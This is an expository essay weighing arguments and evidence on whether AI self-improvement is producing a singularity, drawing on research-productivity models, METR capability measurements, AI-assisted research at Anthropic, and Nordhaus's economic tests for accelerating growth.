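Some critics accept that AI will surpass people but doubt that it will then improve itself at an accelerating rate. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Walsh (2016) expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but thought people might have to program much of it themselves, "painfully". He considered one of his strongest objections to be that getting better at a task differs from getting better at learning. Speech recognisers built with deep learning had become much better at recognising speech, for example, but they had not improved deep learning itself. People, too, can learn a new skill far more easily than they can learn to learn faster.

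That described AI fairly well in 2016, when each program did one task. It applies less well to AI systems that write and test AI software. By 2026, AI companies were increasingly using AI to speed up their own research. The measured speedup is part of the evidence on recent trends. Engineers can also copy and edit an artificial neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain, so the slow growth of human intelligence is a poor guide to how fast AI can improve.

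Walsh also objects that speed is not intelligence, because a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. This is a good objection to forecasts based on chip speed alone, but it has less force once machines can do research, because a mathematician who thinks faster proves more theorems. Chalmers imagined a system that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Such a system would transform the world even if it were no cleverer than they were.

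Walsh also sees no reason why human intelligence should be a tipping point, since it is one range on a scale that runs from cockroaches upwards. He is right that passing the human average need not set anything off. Two other conditions matter in the research equation. AI has to be able to do the research without people, and r has to exceed 1, which the first condition does not guarantee.

Both Walsh and Thorstad expect diminishing returns. Walsh points out that a machine could improve itself infinitely many times and never exceed twice its original intelligence, if the first improvement added half its original intelligence and each later one added half as much as the one before. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had made the same point against Chalmers, who replied that his argument defines each step as an increase of at least a fixed amount. That answers the logical objection but leaves open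 whether machines can keep taking steps of that size.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easiest fish are caught first, and even better anglers are left with the harder ones. He cites the fall in new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He accepts that AI researchers could handle large amounts of knowledge better than people, but says the problems would still get harder. He concludes that even a small decline in research productivity would become very large over many rounds of improvement.

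The decline in research productivity accumulates, but the number of AI researchers also grows, and r compares the two. At r = 1.2, progress accelerates even though research gets harder with every doubling. Thorstad notes that some of the models behind singularity forecasts already include falling research productivity, so the disagreement is about how fast it falls. Drug discovery may be a poor guide to that rate in AI software.

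He also objects that computing power has grown exponentially while its results have grown at best linearly. Ratings in chess and Go and scores in protein folding and weather prediction rose steadily as programmers used exponentially more computation. He finds it hard to believe that computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, although the number of transistors on the best chips grew by that factor.

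The strength of this objection depends on the scale used to measure progress. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. A steady rise in ratings is therefore exponential growth in the odds. Walsh himself remarks that exponential growth on one scale of intelligence is linear on another. To settle the matter, researchers would have to measure how much useful research each improvement lets an AI system do.

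Some problems will stay hard for any computer. If solving a problem with n parts takes 2^n steps, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more parts in the same time. Walsh argues that such limits will make even superhuman machines do badly at some tasks. But human researchers face the same limits and still make progress, often by finding approximate answers. Chalmers thinks it would be very surprising if evolution had brought people close to the upper limit of possible intelligence. Walsh replies that the limit need not be far above us, but neither writer has evidence about where it lies.

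Thorstad's broadest point is that sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary claim and so requires extraordinary evidence. This is fair for forecasts of machines thousands of times more intelligent than people, since r would have to stay above 1 through many doublings. Someone who forecasts faster progress over only the next few doublings claims much less and needs less evidence.

### Returns to research on AI software

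Software could feed back on itself faster than any other technology, because improving it does not require a new factory. But its r is hard to measure. Researchers have to decide how to measure improvement, for example by how much less computation the software needs for the same result. They also have to add up everything that went into the improvement, including people's time and the chips used for experiments.

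Grötschel's production-planning problem suggests that r can be high for some software. If r had been only 1, the 43,000-fold gain from better algorithms would have required cumulative research effort on them to grow 43,000-fold in fifteen years. Mathematicians had already worked on these algorithms for decades, so the total can't have grown nearly that much. But Kurzweil picked this example to show how fast software can improve, and progress on one kind of problem may not carry over to AI.

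For AI itself, the economist Trammell's *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) cites estimates that the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs behind it, which implies an r above 1. The research organisation Forethought is less sure. Its *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software alone can sustain accelerating progress at about 50 per cent.

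Forethought considers two more loops. In one, AI designs better chips, which run more AI, and Forethought puts the chance that this loop is enough by itself at about 65 per cent. In the other, AI helps to produce more chips, and it puts the chance at about 80 per cent. The last figure is the highest because a company that doubles its factories, workers and materials can make at least twice as many chips without a single new idea. All these figures are judgements rather than measurements, and they assume that AI has already taken over AI research. An accelerating loop may also start slowly, especially if each round involves building a factory.

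The loops can also reinforce each other. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy with several research sectors in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops are strong enough together to overcome diminishing returns.

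An example with two sectors shows why the combination matters. Let S be the efficiency of AI software and H the computing power of the chips it runs on. The number of AI researchers is proportional to S × H, since better software and better chips each let more of them run. Suppose both sectors employ a fixed share of these researchers, and m is 1. If r is 0.6 for software and 0.6 for chips, neither sector could keep accelerating alone. But because the number of researchers grows with both, the two values of r add up to 1.2, and progress accelerates.

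In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues describe as simple, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors, and growth reaches a mathematical singularity within six years. They set the simulation's numbers to match trends in AI progress. The six-year projection therefore depends on complete automation of software research and on those trends holding far outside the observed range. The general condition for explosive growth is more reliable because it does not depend on one set of numbers.

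### Computing power and experiments as bottlenecks

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to think. For example, someone has to train a model with a new training method to find out whether it works. If the number of these systems doubles while the computing power for experiments stays the same, they may spend more of their time waiting to run them.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Suppose the two contribute equally, so that research effort is proportional to the square root of their product. If computing power is fixed, doubling the number of researchers then raises effort by only 41 per cent, which cuts an r of 1.2 to 0.6. An estimate from past data could therefore mislead, because companies were buying more chips throughout the period. If every advance instead needs a fixed number of large experiments, adding researchers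 would achieve almost nothing.

But better software can also reduce the computation an experiment needs. If researchers can learn the same thing from a training run that takes half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many tests. The number of experiments would then grow in step with A, as the number of researchers does, and r would stay at 1.2. This works less well for experiments that have to be large, such as checking whether a method still works in a model that occupies a whole data centre.

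Physical experiments are harder to speed up. To learn whether a drug is safe after five years of use, doctors have to wait five years unless they find a reliable substitute for the trial. New chips require mines, factories, machinery and electricity. Thorstad thinks engineers may speed up many of these processes but can't make all of them thousands of times more efficient overnight. He also points out that transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom and one chip factory costs billions of dollars.

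Thorstad uses a calculation from the economist Philippe Aghion to argue that one bottleneck is enough to halt an intelligence explosion. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest keeps its old speed, the whole process is only ten times faster. The calculation does limit the speed, but research that was ten times faster would still be a very large change. The limit also rises as AI takes over more of the work. If only a hundredth of the process stays slow, the limit is a hundred times the old speed. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. It is hard to know in advance whether it would, since the last tasks that people still do may be the hardest to automate.

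Trammell, who heads economics at the research group Epoch AI, raises a different problem, which would remain even if AI could do every task. He finds it implausible that m is constant in the research equation, which would mean that doubling the researchers speeds up progress by the same factor whether there are a hundred or a billion. A robot factory will not double its productivity in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers work on it, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over, and each round has to wait for the one before.

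The same applies to AI research. Some of the calculations in a training run depend on the results of earlier ones, and adding chips lets researchers run more experiments at once but doesn't shorten each one. A million AIs doing research would also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. They might coordinate much better than people, because new copies can start with everything the others know. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell says that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

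He therefore adds to the model the technology for dividing up research and putting the results back together, such as the software with which Anthropic coordinates teams of AI agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual conclusion about r still holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, only later. If it improves just enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

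Trammell still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. But he objects to predicting one, and especially its date, from past values of r alone, because nobody has measured how fast this ability to divide up work improves. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT faster to train, and the same length of time to work on it. Researchers could then see at what group size additional agents mostly duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools increase that size.

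## What AI trends up to late 2026 show

Trammell's experiments would measure how well large groups of AI agents work together. Researchers already have evidence on two simpler questions: how much research AI can do, and whether AI development has sped up. Much of that evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

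METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model is expected to complete with a given probability. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model usually works several times faster than the expert.

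METR pays skilled programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve relating task length to the chance of success, and finds the length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

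METR (2026) calculated in January that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the long run, but every 131 days since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a later fit of 129 days since 2023 (95 per cent confidence interval: 104 to 158 days). That is about sevenfold growth a year, with a range from fivefold to elevenfold. The latest doubling time Faisal gives is 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

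The horizon of any single model is much less certain. For Opus 4.6 the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since updated the measurements with much longer tasks, but METR has to estimate how long people would need for some tasks.

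The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the human task times. A systematic error could move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't affect the growth rate. The growth rate would be wrong if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

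However, multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons before 2025 may come from models crossing this easy range, but later growth can't, because the best models had already passed it.

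The time horizon is better evidence for a singularity than chip speed, because it measures what machines can do. But METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check. METR likens its human times to those of a new employee or freelancer, who lacks an experienced colleague's background. It has also found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the runs that had scored as successes, according to Metavert.

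### Judgement and the choice of experiments

A researcher also has to decide which question to work on and whether a result matters. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tasks of this kind from METR's November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

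The difference probably comes from how companies train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This works well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

TasteVal, a test that Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, gives a more favourable result on one kind of research judgement. In each of its eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model being tested designs experiments and draws conclusions from them. A fixed coding agent runs the experiments, so programming skill should make little difference. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a group of 24 experts. This efficiency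 had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that models were then about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts.

This matters for the feedback loop because, if computing power for experiments limits AI research, a system that learns more from each experiment raises that limit. But Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models their goals. In METR's task, the models had to work out for themselves what would make a test worth having, and failed.

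Exam scores have risen even faster, although they are weaker evidence about research. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8 per cent on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent with access to tools. Scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so they have to level off soon, and that won't show whether AI has stopped improving.

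### Mathematical proofs

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced proofs for several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) lists many of the results. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. In October, the company proved that the number of steps needed to multiply two square tables of numbers with n rows grows no faster than about n to the power 2.25, down from about 2.37 in the best earlier result. Mathematicians outside OpenAI have since published their own account of the proof and generalized it.

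In November, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. In the same week, Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs, five hours apart, of a 47-year-old conjecture that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different. Cogentic, a team of Google AI agents, produced six papers in one day with no human involvement after the initial prompt.

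These results are stronger evidence of research ability than any exam, because the answers were unknown and so couldn't have been in a model's training data. The proofs are also evidence against the suspicion that forecasters choose their milestones after the fact. Bauschard cites Yudkowsky's remark that for decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis, more often than any other problem, as the warning sign of dangerously capable AI.

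It is harder to infer a rate of progress from these results. In August, Claude had improved an old bound, a step toward the Riemann hypothesis, without proving the hypothesis. Bauschard considers the three months between the two results more important than the results themselves. But a problem stays open until a system can complete the whole proof, so steady progress in ability can still produce a sudden burst of famous proofs.

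Bauschard also argues that such discoveries feed back into AI, because neural networks spend most of their time multiplying tables of numbers. That link is weak so far, because the earlier record methods were faster than ordinary ones only for tables too large for any real computer. A better exponent therefore does not necessarily make AI cheaper to train.

### Falling costs and slower growth in chips

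If AI gets cheaper, the same budget can run more AI systems doing research. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later. That cost fell 750-fold, whereas a rate of 13-fold a year would give only about 47-fold in 18 months, so the rate varies greatly from case to case.

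These figures describe abilities that AI already has. A company may reach a score with a large, expensive model and then train a small one to reach the same score, so the price of last year's ability can fall sharply even while the best models improve slowly. For research, the cost of the newest ability matters more, because older models may not be good enough to do the work.

Growth in AI computing power has slowed. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This is still very fast exponential growth, but the percentage rate has fallen, whereas on a hyperbolic curve it would have risen. In November, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because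 newer chips do this work better. It expects that growth to slow too.

So a forecaster can't use chip supply as evidence of general acceleration. If AI development has sped up since 2024, the cause must be better software and research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff looked for such a speed-up inside Anthropic by examining internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and by interviewing about 15 employees. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

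In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says the company is developing its AI systems about twice as fast. This is a broader claim than METR's, because well-specified tasks are only part of what AI systems do.

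The main public evidence is Anthropic's adaptation of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which may make the later speed-up look larger.

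METR is confident that Anthropic did not simply increase its computing power faster. It guesses that AI help with research accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up as of October 2026, though other factors probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

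In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a company whose staff work 12 times faster may still progress only twice as fast. AI improves through better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these contribute equally and experiments have not sped up, labour has to increase four to nine times, the square of the speedup needed in algorithms. Discoveries also get harder as they come faster, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times.

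That is close to the poll's figure, but it depends heavily on the overall speed-up. If the overall speed-up is really 1.4 and algorithms used to supply half of all progress, algorithms have to improve only 1.8 times as fast. The same method then gives a threefold increase in labour, before allowing for discoveries becoming harder to make.

People can also misjudge their own speed. In an earlier METR trial, AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down, although the programmers believed the tools had helped. By February 2026, METR had data suggesting that newer models speed programmers up.

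Other evidence points to a real gain in researchers' output. METR noted in July 2026 that Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If the code is as good as before, METR's economic models all imply that each researcher's output has more than doubled. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using a model METR assigned at random. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. However, this was a pilot with a single task and a result that is easy to measure.

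Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence METR found most informative in its assessment, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which depended on redacted material. Its verdict therefore deserves more weight than a company's own statement, but less than a result other researchers could reproduce.

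Anthropic's public estimates have since moved towards METR's. In August the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of the same report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

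### A jump, a faster pace or a lasting acceleration

A doubled pace over one year has several possible explanations. Anthropic may have made a one-time gain, for example by training a larger kind of model, after which progress returns to the old pace. It may have moved permanently to a faster pace. Or, unlike in the first two cases, the acceleration may be self-sustaining, with each generation of models speeding up research more than the last so that the pace keeps rising.

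The table shows how these possibilities would diverge after October 2026 if Anthropic were then progressing at twice its old pace. It counts progress in months at the old pace. In the last column, the pace doubles every year.

| Months after October 2026 | Back to the old pace | Steady at twice the old pace | Pace keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 14.3 |
| 12 | 12 | 24 | 34.6 |
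| 24 | 24 | 48 | 103.9 |

After three months, the last two columns differ by little more than half a month of progress. Anthropic's index has been rising by about 29 points a year, so that difference is about 0.7 points. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, points out gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between what seem to be versions of the same model, so a difference of 0.7 would be too small to detect. After a year, the difference would be about 13 points, which would be easy to detect.

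The existing data are just as ambiguous. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from the spring of 2026, scored about 5.8 points above the earlier trend. Claude Opus 4.7, from a smaller family of models, scored only about one point above it. This looks like a one-time gain from size. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a jump with no change of pace fits the data only for public models. Unreleased models kept improving quickly after Mythos, and adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. dprkay accepts this but finds that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace also fits the data quite well.

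The pace of AI progress can also change because of a new training method, without AI helping to improve AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of AI ability. Researchers fitted each curve to earlier data and checked how well it predicted the following months. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The curve that described it best used one line for older models and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as older models. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data could not establish an exact growth rate. Progress had not sped up on the fourth measure, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no tools.

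Companies could increase their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. Once it becomes a large part, it can grow only as fast as the total budget. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicts that the growth of time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027. The figures for November 2026 show no slowdown, but it could still come by the end of 2027.

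Growth in the combined revenue of several companies can speed up even when no single company's growth does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, and the total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it.

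Scores through 2027 from both public and unreleased models should show whether progress has returned to its old pace or changed lastingly. To identify a feedback loop, researchers would also have to account for growth in computing power and staff. If AI is driving a self-sustaining acceleration, each doubling of software efficiency should take less time than the last, even when computing power stays the same.

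### Whether the singularity has begun

People who think the singularity has begun, as Altman said in July, can point out that machines now do a substantial part of the work of designing better machines, the process that Good described. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this work seems to have doubled the pace of improvement at Anthropic, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. AI systems also now produce proofs for famous open problems, including one from 1859. Cotra writes that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

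This argument requires only that the loop is now running and getting stronger, not that growth becomes infinite. Its weakest point is the inference that because the pace has increased, it will keep increasing. Cotra's extrapolation assumes this, but a single doubling is too little evidence to establish it.

A sceptic can accept all these results and still doubt that a singularity is near. Nearly all of them involve work that a computer can check, which is also where current training methods are most effective. Aghion calculates that research can at most double its pace if people still do half the work at their old speed, so a doubling is consistent with AI soon reaching a limit. The sceptic can also point out that the figure falls to 1.4 when other developers are included, and that growth in chip sales has slowed.

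Agreement between different measures may also be weaker evidence than it appears. Lewis (2026) suggests in *General capability* that the Epoch index and time horizons may both show an acceleration because they share measurement flaws. The unit of the Epoch index depends on a statistical model, and developers and testers choose benchmarks with current AI in mind. If both measures favour the skills that companies now train for, both will show an acceleration even if other abilities are not improving any faster.

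The two sides disagree most about whether AI can learn the parts of research that are hard to check. TasteVal is evidence that it can, at least when someone else sets the goal, though METR's failed test designs suggest that it had not done so by November 2026. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised by the failures on open-ended tasks and that much more work is needed to understand what they mean.

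Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a middle position. He divides the feedback loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better AI. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. He is less sure about the second. Progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in computing power, which rules out the view that extra labour is useless without more experiments. A shortage of experiments could still become serious later. He thinks the third stage is slightly stronger than he had believed.

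Davidson therefore strongly expects full automation of AI research to come sooner than he previously thought, but is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. He writes that this second question, which depends on whether r is above 1, "still could go either way". Even if progress does not keep accelerating, he expects automation to make it two to three times faster, and he doubts society could cope with that.

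## Looking for a singularity in economic data

If AI progress speeds up as much as Davidson expects, the effects should eventually spread from AI companies to the rest of the economy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* likewise infers from Kurzweil's theory that the growth rate of incomes should rise as technology accelerates. Economists measure incomes, investment and productivity regularly, so they can look for that rise.

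William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, proposed the best-known way to look for a singularity in economic data. His draft paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) defines a singularity as a sharp and continuing rise in economic growth after information technology crosses some boundary. He set the threshold for growth at 20 per cent a year, which would double the economy in less than four years. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) sets a similar threshold of 30 per cent a year for "explosive" growth.

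### How cheap computing could speed up the whole economy

Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014. Economic growth did not speed up in the same way because, as he puts it, "the economy does not run on bits alone". Production also needs labour, energy and materials, which would still cost money even if computing were free.

The effect of cheap computing therefore depends on how easily companies can use it in place of other inputs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose computing becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to labour. If the elasticity is 1.25, companies use roughly 12.5 per cent more computing for each hour of labour, so computing takes up a larger share of their spending. If it is 0.75, they use about 7.5 per cent more, and the share falls.

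Nordhaus's model has two inputs. One is information capital, such as computers and software, and the other is labour, which stands for everything else:

Y = F(AK, L)

dK/dt = sY

Here Y is output, K is the amount of capital, A is how productive each unit of capital is, L is labour, and s is the fraction of output that people invest. In a competitive economy, output then grows at a weighted average of the growth rates of the two inputs:

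growth of Y = v × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − v) × growth of L

The weight v is capital's share of national income. If the elasticity, σ, is constant, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share is proportional to

(AK/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

AK/L is the effective amount of capital per worker. Since A rises quickly, this amount keeps growing, and there are three possible results:

- If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative and capital's share shrinks towards zero. Output ends up growing only as fast as labour, so output per person stops rising.
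- If σ is exactly 1, the shares stay constant and growth settles at a steady rate.
- If σ is above 1, capital's share rises towards 1 and growth keeps increasing.

In the last case, output eventually becomes proportional to AK. If A improves at a constant rate h, then

growth of Y = h + s(Y/K)

In this model, companies use part of their output to buy more computers, which produce more output, and each generation of computers is better than the last. Output per unit of capital, Y/K, grows at the rate h, so the economy's growth rate rises every year. As the Overcoming Bias blog post *Failed Singularity Model* points out, growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes.

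*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) criticises Nordhaus for not distinguishing growth that becomes infinite on a definite date from growth that becomes infinite only as time goes to infinity. Nordhaus's equation describes the latter, because it produces double exponential growth like Kurzweil's. To reach infinity on a definite date, the model would need another feedback loop in which higher output also makes A improve faster.

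Nordhaus simulated how quickly growth would take off with constant labour, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 per cent a year. Growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. It passes 20 per cent a year around when capital's share passes 80 per cent.

The wait is long because, with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, the ratio of capital's share to labour's is proportional to effective capital per worker raised to the power of only 0.2. For capital's share to rise from 40 to 80 per cent, that ratio has to rise sixfold, which takes 6⁵, or about 7,800, times as much effective capital per worker.

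Wages also rise in the simulation, and by year 80 they are growing by 200 per cent a year. Labour's share of income becomes tiny, but total income is vastly larger. For example, if output per worker rises tenfold while labour's share falls from 60 to 20 per cent, the average wage still more than triples.

Consumers could also raise growth by spending more of their money on the products that improve fastest. Nordhaus considers this route weaker, because growth could never exceed the rate at which the fastest industry improves. He also finds little sign of it in American data on 89 categories of consumer spending since 1929. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

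### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus tested the model against American data in a draft paper, then published a revised version under the same title in an economics journal (Nordhaus 2021). Both versions use the same six tests. The draft concludes that the singularity "is not near", while the published version is slightly more cautious, calling this conclusion "tentative" and adding that the tests can give early warning. The blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reprints the published version's opening pages. The results below are from the draft.

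A singularity needs an elasticity of substitution above 1. Earlier estimates ranged from about 0.7, for American manufacturing, to about 1.25. Nordhaus's own estimate for American business from 1948 to 2014 is 1.08 if technology has improved capital and labour equally, and 0.66 if it has steadily favoured one of them. For information-processing equipment alone, he gets 1.57 for 1929 to 2015 but only 0.71 for the years after 2000. He calls the result ambiguous. This is a serious gap, because the elasticity determines whether his model produces runaway growth or stagnation, and the same data are compatible with both.

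If a singularity were approaching, growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, should be speeding up. US data show no sign of this: productivity grew fastest in the 1950s, and by only 1 per cent a year between 2000 and 2014. An acceleration would have been weaker evidence for a singularity than this result is against one, since productivity can speed up for reasons unrelated to computers.

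If a singularity is approaching, capital's share of income should rise towards 100 per cent. The share has risen by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, which fits this prediction. At that pace it would reach 80 per cent around 2100, give or take 20 years. (Nordhaus's summary table gives 100 years, but a rise from about 40 per cent would take about 85.) Nordhaus suspects that the measured rise is too high, because the figures count some things as capital income that have little to do with machines, such as the value of living in one's own home.

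**Capital compared with output.** Nordhaus expected the amount of capital, adjusted for quality, to grow increasingly fast relative to output. It instead fell relative to output by 0.5 per cent a year from 1960 to 1990, 1.2 per cent in the 1990s and 0.2 per cent from 2000 to 2012, so this test for a singularity was negative. The stock of computers grew much faster than output, but it was too small a part of total capital to reverse the decline.

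As the economy approaches a singularity, computers, software and similar assets should make up nearly all capital. Information-processing equipment and intellectual property together rose from 4.6 per cent of private capital in 1960 to 10.1 per cent in 2012. This rise is in the predicted direction, but Nordhaus estimates that the share is more than a century away from 80 per cent. At its average growth rate from 1960 to 2012, it would take about 140 years to get there. The share of information-processing equipment fell between 1990 and 2012, so all of the rise in that period came from intellectual property.

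Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. Nordhaus replied that businesses buy 77 per cent of information technology. If airlines, for example, were getting much better computers than statisticians realised, the airlines' own productivity would appear to jump. He found no general jump outside the computer industry, so this result is negative too.

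Consumers buy the other 23 per cent, which is about 2.5 per cent of national output. Nordhaus supposes that the statistics understate productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year, and calculates that measured growth in the whole economy would be 0.025 points too low. The correct figure is 0.25 points (2.5 per cent of 10). That error would be noticeable next to measured productivity growth of 1 per cent, but it would not hide growth anywhere near 20 per cent.

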